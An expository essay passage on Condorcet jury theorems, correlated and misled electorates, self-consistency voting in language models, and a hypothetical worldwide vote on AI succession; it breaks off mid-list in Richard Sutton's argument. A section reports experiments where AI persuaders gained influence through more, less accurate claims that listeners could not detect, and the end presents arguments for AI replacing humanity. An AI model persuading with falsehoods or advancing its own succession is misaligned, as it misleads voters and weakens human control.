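Some defenders of democracy argue that it does not matter if most voters know almost nothing. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro pointed out that independent random errors tend to cancel. The economist Bryan Caplan criticizes the argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, but illustrates it with an electorate in which 99 per cent of people vote at random and 1 per cent are well informed. The random votes split almost evenly, giving each side about 49.5 per cent of the total, so the informed 1 per cent decide the election. This result is called the "miracle of aggregation".

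The theorem for unequal voters implies that a small informed minority can make a large electorate very likely to be right. In *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, Miller (1994) describes a "black and white" model in which a fraction *f* of the group is always right and the rest have a competence of one half. The average competence is then (1 + *f*)/2, which is above one half for any positive *f*, but the electorate has to be large for its majority to be reliable. If 1 per cent are informed, a group of 1,001 is right with probability 0.62 and a group of 100,001 with probability 0.999.

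Everything depends on the uninformed having a competence of exactly one half, or very nearly. Suppose that it is 1/2 − *d*, because of a false belief that is slightly more common than its opposite. The average competence is then

$$f+(1-f)\left(\tfrac12-d\right)$$

and it exceeds one half only if

$$f>\frac{d}{\tfrac12+d}$$

With *d* = 0.05, the informed must make up just over 9 per cent of the voters. If they make up 5 per cent, the average is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, and a large electorate is almost certainly wrong. In a group of 100,000, the expected number of correct votes is 47,750, and the actual number typically differs from this by only about 150. The 1 per cent in Caplan's example can produce a correct majority only if the other 99 per cent have a competence above 0.4949.

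The informed may also make mistakes. If their competence is *c* rather than 1, the required share rises to *d*/(*c* − 1/2 + *d*):

| Competence of the uninformed | Share needed if the informed are always right | Share needed if the informed are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 0.49 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.45 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.40 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.30 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

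The table gives shares of the votes cast, so turnout matters. If 5 per cent of the population are always right and the rest are right with probability 0.45, the majority is wrong when everyone votes. But if half of the uninformed stay home, the informed cast 9.5 per cent of the votes, average competence rises to 0.502, and a large electorate is almost certainly right. Giving informed voters extra votes would have a similar effect, if officials could identify them.

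In this calculation, a false belief also does more harm than ignorance. If the 95 per cent forgot their false belief and guessed, average competence would rise from 0.4775 to 0.525, even though no one had learned anything. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, argues that voters' actual errors are systematic and "compound rather than cancel"; a later section covers the evidence. In a worldwide vote on AI succession with eight billion voters, offsetting even a shared lean of five percentage points towards the wrong option would take more than 727 million people who were certain to vote correctly.

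## Why competence depends on the question asked

The calculations so far assume that votes are independent, but real voters share evidence and influences, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

### What copying does to a large electorate

An opinion leader is a simple source of correlation between votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues in which each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose everyone who decides alone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.4, and each voter copies with probability 0.25. If the leader is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly right. If the leader is wrong, that probability is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The electorate is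 therefore right 40 per cent of the time, as often as its leader, whereas without copying it would almost never be right.

Copying weakens the favourable result in the same way. If competence is 0.6 and voters copy the leader one time in four, the other voters are right with probability 0.70 when the leader is right and 0.45 when the leader is wrong, so the electorate is right 60 per cent of the time instead of almost always. At this competence, the leader decides the result whenever voters copy more than one time in six.

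### Holding the circumstances fixed

Once the leader has chosen, the other votes are independent again, and the ordinary theorem applies to them with a competence of 0.55 or 0.30. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, extend this step to everything voters share. They hold fixed voters' shared evidence and ways of thinking, and conditions such as heat or noise. They also fix which option is correct, because one answer may be easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, one juror's correct vote is evidence that the defendant is guilty, and so that the other jurors are right too.

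Once we fix the evidence and influences that everyone faces, one vote gives no further information about another, provided that voters do not influence each other's votes directly. The remaining chance comes from personal factors, such as whether a juror is tired, hungry, inattentive or troubled by back pain. Competence now means a voter's probability of voting correctly given these shared conditions.

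When votes are made independent by considering a single decision, competence can no longer be assumed to exceed one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in the security camera footage. Jurors who are right in most trials will nearly all convict him, and the few who acquit may simply have ignored the footage. The jurors are competent on average over all trials, but their votes are correlated, whereas in this trial their votes are independent but their competence is far below one half. Theorems that conclude large crowds are infallible require independence and competence at the same time, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that real decisions almost never meet both conditions.

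Competence also depends on how a ballot divides up the options. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge could be replaced by one between a specific road bridge, with two lanes and no street lights, and every other possible bridge. Voters will probably fail to pick the specific design when it is best, but will almost always be right when some other bridge is best. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstates this point as an objection to jury theorems in general, but they accept it for ballots whose options differ greatly in how specific they are. A ballot that set one detailed plan for AI succession against every alternative would be an example.

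### How often a very large electorate is right

Suppose that an electorate faces a question *x* drawn at random from a large set, and write $p_x$ for the voters' competence on it. The ordinary theorem applies to each question, so over the whole set a very large electorate's chance of being right tends to

$$\Pr\!\left(p_x>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,\Pr\!\left(p_x=\tfrac12\right)$$

The probability that the electorate is right equals the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. The reverse result still holds on each individual misleading question, and the voters' shared influences do not weaken it, because $p_x$ already includes them.

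Two sets of questions show how far the electorate's record can differ from that of its members. In the first, voters have a competence of 0.6 on 80 per cent of the questions and 0.3 on the other 20 per cent. A single voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. In the second, voters have a competence of 0.95 on 40 per cent of the questions and 0.45 on the other 60 per cent, so a single voter is right with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65. Majorities of different sizes do as follows:

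| Voters | First set: chance of a correct majority | Second set: chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.562 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.644 |
| 101 | 0.783 | 0.494 |
| Very many | 0.800 | 0.400 |

The voters in the second set are more competent on average, but a large electorate of them is right only half as often. Majority voting can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points on questions where each voter is right 95 per cent of the time, while on the others it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 45 per cent to almost zero.

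The electorate can also do better than its members' average suggests. If voters have a competence of 0.55 on 60 per cent of questions and 0.1 on the rest, each is right only 37 per cent of the time, but a very large electorate is right 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy depends on the share of questions on which competence exceeds one half, which cannot be determined from the average over all questions.

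A good general record therefore does not protect a given question. An electorate of the first kind gets four questions in five right, and on the fifth it is almost certainly wrong. If AI succession were one of its misleading questions, its success on the others would not help. Nor could the voters simply check which kind of question they faced. As Dietrich and Spiekermann note, whether the evidence on a question is misleading depends on which option is correct, and that is what the voters are trying to find out. (A later section asks whether a record on similar past questions could serve as a test.)

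### How often real questions mislead crowds

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions from 50 domains to 1,707 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and collected about 510,000 responses. Thirty of the domains, with 600 questions in total, were multiple-choice. For example, participants named the species of a tree or judged whether a news story about a US election was real. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Among participants who saw nobody else's answers, the most popular answer was right on 72 per cent of the multiple-choice questions.

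The most popular answer was wrong on 28 per cent of the questions, or about 170. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each version of the experiment, so chance can explain only the closest of these failures. On the rest, people really were more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one. The 28 per cent figure can't be applied directly to referendums, because most of the questions had more than two options, and the share of failures partly reflects the researchers' decision to avoid both questions that everyone could answer and questions on which nobody could become an expert.

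In the average multiple-choice domain, the same crowds scored at about the 87th percentile of individual participants over 20 questions. They benefited from being more consistent than individual experts, who also made mistakes. But a crowd's score for a domain does not show which questions it got wrong.

Shared influence made the crowds worse. Some participants saw the most frequent answers so far before giving their own, and in this group the most popular answer was right on only 67 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. The first three people to answer any question saw no earlier answers, so chance determined whether it began with good or bad ones. When the first three did badly, the crowd that saw the running consensus did not recover, but crowds that saw only the three latest answers, or three answers from the most confident participants, did. Displaying the consensus had apparently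 made some questions misleading.

Simoiu and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy when individuals were better than chance and reduced it when they were worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect deliberation to help because it spreads evidence, and they treat whatever it spreads as part of the shared circumstances. Koriat's result suggests that the benefit depends on whether the evidence already favours the truth.

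A study of American football betting, also cited by Simoiu and colleagues, shows how a shared habit can help a crowd on some questions and mislead it on others. Thousands of people predicted the winners of games, with a handicap that made the favourite and the underdog equally likely to win. The crowd chose the favourite in more than 90 per cent of games, so it could be right in at most about 60 per cent, however many people took part. Its preference for favourites led it to the wrong answer in most of the games that the underdog won.

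Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared two-option decisions in nine domains and found that the relationship between the size of a majority and its accuracy took many different forms. So a majority of a given size can be good evidence in one domain and poor evidence in another.

### When a committee of five beats a crowd

A committee that makes many decisions will meet both easy and difficult ones, and usually cannot tell in advance which kind comes next. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used computer simulations and mathematical analysis to study how large such a group should be. In their model, a share *e* of the tasks is easy, with an individual accuracy $p_E$ above one half, and the rest are difficult, with an accuracy $p_D$ below one half. A randomly chosen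 group of *n* people then has an average accuracy of

$$e\,P_n(p_E)+(1-e)\,P_n(p_D)$$

where $P_n$ is Condorcet's formula. In lecture slides, Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, gave estimates of the two accuracies from other researchers' data:

| Domain | Individual accuracy on easy tasks | Individual accuracy on difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.41 |
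| Economics | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 |

The accuracies in the second column must be below one half, because a task counts as difficult when most people get it wrong. How far below they fall is informative. At an accuracy of 0.34 or even 0.43, an electorate of thousands would have almost no chance of being right.

If four in five elections are easy, the election figures give a probability of being right of 0.772 for one expert, 0.833 for a group of five and 0.8 for a very large group. On easy elections, a group of five is already right 98.6 per cent of the time, so a larger group gains little. On difficult elections, a group of five has a 22 per cent chance of being right, because a random draw sometimes includes at least three of the minority who are right, while a very large group has no chance. Galesic and colleagues call an environment "friendly" when accuracy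 on easy tasks is further above one half than accuracy on difficult tasks is below it. In such an environment, the gains from adding voters on easy tasks run out sooner than the losses on difficult ones, so beyond some size every additional pair of voters lowers average accuracy. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, summarises the practical advice as using groups of five to seven randomly selected members.

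Dietrich and Spiekermann reach a different conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups, because they assume a different mixture of questions. They assume that any competence above one half is at least as common as the competence equally far below it, so that 0.7, for example, is at least as common as 0.3. An extra pair of voters helps at 0.7 exactly as much as it harms at 0.3, so under this assumption larger groups never do worse overall. The assumption fails in the election example, where 0.34 occurs and 0.66 does not.

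Galesic's figures are averages, so they don't show which mixture is realistic. If a fifth of elections had an accuracy of 0.34, a fifth 0.66 and three fifths 0.953, the easy ones would still average 0.88, and Dietrich and Spiekermann's assumption would hold. Group accuracy would then keep rising with group size.

### Repeated answers from a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times and get a fresh answer each time, which they can't do with a person. A common technique called self-consistency draws many answers to one question from the same model and returns the most frequent one. The answers are independent once the question is fixed, because every draw starts from the same model and text and only the random choices differ. Researchers can then estimate the model's competence on each question from the share of its answers that are correct. For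 such samples, *Odds Law* (2026) derives the exponential bound given earlier, for competence both above and below one half.

Yes-or-no judgements come closest to Condorcet's setting. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether a long research report or a record of programming work met a stated requirement, and compared the verdicts with human labels on 2,458 items. Majority voting over repeated verdicts improved overall accuracy, with diminishing returns. But on 19.8 per cent of the items, competence over nine runs was below one half. On these items, accuracy fell from 10.5 per cent with one vote to 6.5 with three, 4.4 with five, 2.4 with seven and zero with nine. The last figure had to be zero because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to select the items. Even a single verdict on these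 items was wrong nearly nine times in ten, so the errors were mostly systematic and repetition could not remove them.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. He drew 64 answers to each question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of the most frequent one:

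| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 answers | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Voting raised average accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on most questions, for the same reason as in the two sets above. A vote among 64 answers uses all or nearly all of the answers collected for a question, so its accuracy on that question is almost always 0 or 100%. Voting does worse than a single answer whenever the most common answer is wrong and at least one of the 64 is right. On the minority of questions where the correct answer was the most common, voting made success certain, and these gains slightly outweighed the more numerous losses. The largest loss was 47 percentage points, on a question that Qwen answered correctly nearly half the time but where one wrong answer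 was more common.

Bahuguna fixed his predictions in advance and confirmed them on 151 held-out questions. He also tested two rules for deciding when to vote, one based on agreement among the first few answers and the other on the model's uncertainty as it produced each piece of text. Neither rule changed accuracy by more than 0.002 compared with always voting.

Both models are weak by current standards, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing, so the shares in the table are poor evidence about stronger systems. They are even poorer evidence about people, because 64 answers from one model are like votes from 64 people with identical experience, who tend to be wrong on the same questions.

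Models that reason at length before answering may concentrate their mistakes further. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise unchanged models and compared 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. This weakens the protection that scattered errors give a vote among several options. But reasoning also cut the number of questions on which a vote could make a difference by a factor of 2.7, and the overall harm to voting was smaller than the concentration of errors alone would suggest. Althoubi also gave more weight to answers in which the model was more confident, but across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote.

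## How voters come to do worse than chance

Ignorance alone cannot push a voter's competence below one half, because someone who knows nothing about a question with two options can only guess and will be right half the time. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, mention the objection that people can hardly do systematically worse than random, however uninformed they are. If that were true, the reverse result would never apply, and even a small informed minority would be enough for a large electorate of guessers to choose the right answer.

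Voters who guess at random do no worse than chance on average, but many wrong votes are not guesses. To be reliably wrong, a voter must be responding to something connected with the question. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, considers such a voter no more mysterious than a coin that keeps landing heads less than half the time. Just as the coin must be unfair, the voter must be biased or misinformed.

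Estlund also observes that some well-informed people must have a competence below one half. Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress vote against each other on many issues. If two groups always take opposite sides on questions that have a correct answer, their competences add up to 1, so when one group is right 60 per cent of the time, the other is right 40 per cent. Two equally large parties of this kind would average exactly one half, so this does not put Congress as a whole below one half.

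Goodin and Estlund suggest that a whole electorate's competence could fall below one half if all the voters relied on the same misleading source and so erred together. Their example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which allowed President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Vietnam. Only two senators opposed it. Goodin and Estlund think the senators did not judge independently but all relied on Johnson's fabrications.

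### Errors that many people share

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan uses a 1996 survey to argue that voters tend to err in the same direction. Interviewers asked 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions about the economy, such as whether high taxes, foreign aid or immigration were reasons why it was not doing better. Caplan reasoned that if the public's mistakes were random, they would cancel out and the two groups' average answers would be about the same, but on most questions the averages differed. The public was more suspicious of markets and of dealings with foreigners than the economists were, more inclined to value jobs for their own sake, and more pessimistic about the economy.

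Perhaps the economists were the biased group, since they earn more than most people, have safer jobs and may favor free markets. Caplan controlled for income, job security, political views and other factors, and most of the gap remained. He could not rule out that economists learn some shared mistakes in their training. Guessing could also produce part of the gap, because random answers on a fixed scale average out to its middle, while economists often gave answers near one end. But guessing cannot explain the answers on foreign aid, where the public's average was on the opposite side of the middle from the economists'.

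Voters can share a bias and still have an average competence above one half. Suppose economists are right about some claim, and 95 per cent of them accept it but only 60 per cent of the public do. The public's mistakes lean in one direction, yet a referendum on the claim would still come out right. Caplan's comparison shows that the public's errors do not simply cancel, but it does not show on how many questions they produce a wrong majority.

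Some surveys of factual knowledge show that most people were wrong. In 2017 the Swedish foundation Gapminder asked nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries twelve questions about global trends. Each question had three options, so random guessing would have produced four correct answers on average. According to *Factfulness* (2018), by Hans Rosling, Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund, the participants averaged about two. Only 7 per cent knew that the share of the world's population living in extreme poverty had almost halved in the previous twenty years. The other options were that it had almost doubled or stayed about the same.

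The Roslings thought that schools teach people a picture of poor countries that is decades out of date, and that the news then shows them mostly disasters. The resulting false beliefs come from sources people trust, much like the "prejudices" that worried Condorcet.

The Roslings were looking for widespread misconceptions, so their questions are not a fair sample of what people know. On most of the twelve, the correct answer was the most encouraging one, so anyone who thought the world was getting worse would miss nearly all of them for the same reason. Most participants correctly answered a thirteenth question, on whether the climate would get warmer. The survey shows that large majorities can be wrong about important and well-documented facts, but it cannot show how common such questions are.

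### Rational voters with lopsided evidence

Voters can fall below one half without any bias or false information. Cato (2025), in *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, imagines voters who must choose between two policies, L and R, each of which is equally likely to be correct. Each voter independently receives one of two pieces of evidence, which economists call signals. The probability of receiving each signal depends on which policy is correct:

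| | If L is correct | If R is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Signal B | 0.7 | 0.9 |

All the voters know these numbers and reason perfectly. A voter who receives A calculates that the probability of L is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and votes for L. A voter who receives B calculates that the probability of R is 0.9/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.5625 and votes for R.

If R is correct, 90 per cent of voters receive B and vote correctly. If L is correct, 70 per cent of them still receive B, so they vote for R and are wrong. Competence is therefore 0.9 when R is correct and 0.3 when L is correct, and a large electorate chooses R either way. The electorate is right half the time, although each voter is right 60 per cent of the time.

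The problem comes from signal B, which most voters receive in both cases. It favours R only slightly, but every vote counts equally, however weak the evidence behind it, so the 70 per cent of voters who have a weak reason for R outvote the 30 per cent who have a strong reason for L.

Cato thinks that lopsided evidence of this kind is common. He supposes that half of the people with a certain fever have COVID-19, and that 10 per cent of those who have it lose their sense of taste or smell, compared with 1 per cent of the others. A feverish person who can still taste and smell should conclude that they probably do not have the disease, since the probability that they do is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 0.48. Nine out of ten infected people would then reason correctly to a false conclusion. He also mentions a candidate for office who has dementia. Few voters are likely to see a clear sign of it,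 so most will sensibly conclude that the candidate is well. He writes that evidence of a candidate's unfitness or of a fundamental policy error is often hard to obtain, even for experts.

When there are more options than signals, the correct option may get no votes. Cato adds a policy M to L and R, makes all three equally likely to be correct, and sets the probability of receiving signal A at 0.7 if L is correct, 0.6 if M is correct and 0.3 if R is correct. Voters who receive A think L is most likely to be correct, and those who receive B think R is. Nobody votes for M, so competence is zero when M is correct.

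Replacing ordinary voters with experts does not solve this problem. Suppose experts reason as in the first example while everyone else votes at random. If L is correct, a large panel of experts is almost certainly wrong, while a majority of people voting at random is right half the time. If R is correct, the experts are almost certainly right. Each method is right half the time on average, so Cato does not conclude that random voting is better overall.

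A rational voter who knows the true probabilities picks the option that their signal makes more likely, so averaged over all the situations they might face, they are right with a probability of at least one half. Such voters can still be far below one half in the situation they are actually in, as Cato's voters are whenever L is correct. To be below one half on average over many questions, voters must also misjudge how strongly their evidence supports each option.

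### Truths too specific to believe

Cato's mechanism is strongest when one option is much more specific than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel deciding whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees Celsius. Even if it will, the evidence will probably also fit a rise of 2.2 or 2.4 degrees. Suppose ten values, including 2.3, are equally likely. Every sensible member of the panel rejects 2.3 and is right nine times in ten. When the true value is 2.3, all of them are wrong, and a larger panel would do no better.

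The panel's overall accuracy is 0.9, but its competence is zero whenever the specific claim is true. The same applies to the detailed bridge design in the previous section, which voters can reject without being prejudiced against it.

Estlund calls a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement. He describes blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If someone asks them whether the animal is an elephant, tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. But "no" covers every other animal, such as a hippopotamus, a rhinoceros or a horse, so it is the more sensible answer for men who know so little, and all of them may wrongly give it.

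Suppose several men are touching an elephant, and each gives a probability of 0.3 to its being an elephant and 0.1 to each of seven other animals. If the question is "Which animal is it?", each man's best guess is the elephant, and all of them are right. If the question is "Is it an elephant?", each man's best answer is "no", and all of them are wrong. Their evidence and reasoning are the same in both cases, so the change in wording alone lowers their competence from one to zero.

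The same thing can happen on a ballot. Suppose that the options are A, B and C, that A is correct, and that the favourites of a large electorate split 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If people vote for a policy only when it is their favourite, the result depends on the question:

| Question on the ballot | Share voting correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C? | 40% | A wins, which is right |
| A, yes or no? | 40% | A loses, which is wrong |
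| B, yes or no? | 65% | B loses, which is right |

If officials put A, the correct option, to the vote first and would hold a second vote between B and C only if A failed, A would be eliminated before the second vote began. Officials could do this without misleading anyone about the merits of A.

Officials can split up or lump together nearly any political proposal in this way. There is no single right way to count the alternatives, so Estlund concludes that nobody can simply assume that voters do better than chance. The same reasoning applies to assuming that they do worse.

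Estlund thinks that conversation could help. If the blind men described to each other what they had touched, they would probably recognise the elephant, though he concedes that discussion can also lead groups into error. As with the group discussions in the previous section, the benefit depends on whether the evidence people pool favours the truth.

### Persuasion that does not depend on truth

The mistakes described so far can happen without anyone trying to mislead voters. A persuader can also deliberately push people towards the wrong option, and recent experiments have measured how well AI systems do this in conversation.

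Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

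The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

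Researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI models made. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The more persuasive conversations contained more information, but a smaller share of it was true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters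 did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not eliminate the AI's advantage.

The gap closed when the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without these limits, the systems averaged 294 words per message and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The limits reduced the number of claims to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. The researchers did not vary accuracy separately, so this is a correlation, but it suggests people respond to the quantity of claims whether or not they are true.

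The listeners could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so the accuracy of what listeners heard depended on which model they got.

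These findings suggest how an electorate's average competence could fall below one half. Among listeners who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour the correct option, and a single conversation just before the vote would persuade 48 per cent of them to switch. If 35 per cent of the electorate had such a conversation and nobody else changed sides, the correct option would lose its majority.

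That calculation favors the persuader. The participants volunteered for paid conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, which most voters would not sit through. The debaters chose positions they expected to be easy to defend. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a persuader would have to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

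In a real campaign, the other side could use AI systems too. If both sides had equal access to equally good systems and to voters' time, their efforts might roughly cancel. But the side that was right would gain little from being right, because voters could not tell true claims from false ones. The result would depend more on which side had the better system or reached more people.

The same techniques can also raise competence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots talked people into them. Because listeners do not filter out falsehoods, the researchers expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend mostly on who builds and deploys the systems. One system can talk to millions of voters, so a mistake or deception by its operators would push all those voters in the same direction.

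### Why voters do not simply switch sides

A voter with a competence of 0.3 could reach 0.7 by always voting against their own judgement. Rational voters below one half would therefore seem to have an easy remedy. Romaniega Sancho describes the same remedy as a voting rule. If officials know each independent voter's competence *p*, the most accurate way to combine the votes is to give each one a weight of

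$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This weight is zero when a voter's competence is one half and negative when it is lower, and a negative weight turns a vote for one option into a vote for the other. Romaniega Sancho considers this a problem in real elections and gives every voter a positive weight instead.

Reversing one's vote works as a remedy only for voters who know that they are below one half on the question at hand. Nobody can coherently believe both that an option is probably correct and that they are probably wrong to think so. Voters who became convinced that they were probably wrong would change their minds and vote for the other option sincerely. Those who remain below one half therefore don't know that they are. The jurors who saw footage of the innocent defendant's double have no reason to reverse their votes unless they already know that he is innocent.

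People can sometimes learn that they tend to get a whole class of questions wrong. Someone who had read about Gapminder's results could pick the most encouraging answer to every question, and would have done very well on the original twelve. But the same habit would fail on questions about trends that are getting worse. To correct for a known bias, a voter needs to know whether it misleads people on the question at hand.

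Cato's voters, by contrast, know exactly how their evidence works and are unsure only about which policy is correct. Reversing every vote would not help them, because it would raise their competence from 0.3 to 0.7 if L is correct but lower it from 0.9 to 0.1 if R is. A large electorate would then choose L whichever policy is correct, instead of R. In 1996, the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks brought a subtler way to use such knowledge into the study of jury theorems.

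Their starting point is that a vote matters only if the other votes are tied. Suppose that nine of Cato's voters choose by majority, and that one of them has received signal B. Left to herself, she would vote for R. But her vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four, and if they vote sincerely, that means four of them received A. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of L by 3, and each B, including her own, multiplies them by 7/9. The odds in favour of L are then

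$$3^4\times\left(\tfrac79\right)^5\approx 23$$

So in the only case where her vote changes the outcome, L is correct with probability about 0.96, and she should vote for L, against her own evidence.

If all the voters who received B reasoned this way, everyone would vote for L and the votes would provide no information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jurors might likewise all acquit a defendant they all believe guilty. Such unanimous voting is not stable either, because each voter assumed that the others were voting sincerely. In a stable outcome, which game theorists call an equilibrium, no voter could do better by changing only their own voting plan.

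Andrew McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, showed that when voters want the same result, the voting plans that give the group its best chance of being right form an equilibrium. If one voter could raise that chance by voting differently, the plans would not have been the best, so no voter has a reason to depart from them. So if any way of voting would make a large electorate almost certainly right, some equilibrium makes it at least as likely to be right.

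Such a way of voting exists in Cato's example. Everyone who receives A votes for L, and everyone who receives B votes for L with probability 3/8 and otherwise for R. If L is correct, each voter chooses it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/8 = 0.5625. If R is correct, each voter chooses it with probability 0.9 × 5/8 = 0.5625. Individual voters are now right about 56 per cent of the time instead of 60. But competence is above one half in both cases, so 1,001 voters would choose correctly with a probability above 0.9999, compared with about one half when they voted sincerely.

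Lopsided evidence therefore leads rational voters to the wrong choice only if they vote sincerely. Cato says he assumes they do and leaves strategic voting aside. Voting strategically is difficult, though, because voters have to know how often each signal appears when each policy is correct, and the right share of them have to vote against their evidence. If fewer than two in seven of those who receive B vote for L, the electorate still wrongly chooses R when L is correct. If more than four in nine do, it wrongly chooses L when R is correct. Voters who are deceived about how reliable the evidence is would also get the calculation wrong.

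Strategic voting also works only when voters hold different evidence, so that each can learn something from how the others would vote. When a shared false belief or the same deceptive campaign has misled everyone, a voter can learn little about the truth from a tie among the others, and no voting strategy can recover information that none of the voters has.

Even voters who could do the calculation might not want to act on it. The Encyclopedia notes that a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result in a large electorate, so wanting to affect the result gives voters almost no reason to vote against their own judgement. A slight preference for voting honestly is enough to outweigh that reason. Cato's voters who received B would then vote for R, and R would win whether or not it was correct.

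## Whether a vote on replacing humanity with AI would fall below one half

A worldwide vote on AI succession would have billions of voters, so even a slight lean towards the wrong option would almost certainly decide the result. Whether they would lean that way depends on what succession would involve, what people think of it, and which answer is correct.

### The arguments for a successor

People who favour succession often describe AI systems as humanity's children. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Wired* magazine in 1995 that people could "build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions", according to an archive of predictions at Elon University. He meant robots. He expected them to become as intelligent as people by 2040 and then displace people as the dominant form of life, and this did not worry him.

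The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AI systems are literally humanity's descendants. He says evolutionary theory counts as a descendant any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it. Culture passes on features, as DNA does, and AI systems inherit human culture. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and Hanson thinks people should treat AI as they would descendants.

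By his own criteria, this argument supports having AI heirs as well as human ones more than it supports replacement. He writes that the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants", and AI systems that displaced people's biological descendants would do badly on that test. A reader of the post also objected that people rarely care about descendants as such, but care about particular people and about humanity in general.

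Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession will happen whatever people feel about it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four steps:

1. No government or organisation imposes a single point of view on humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
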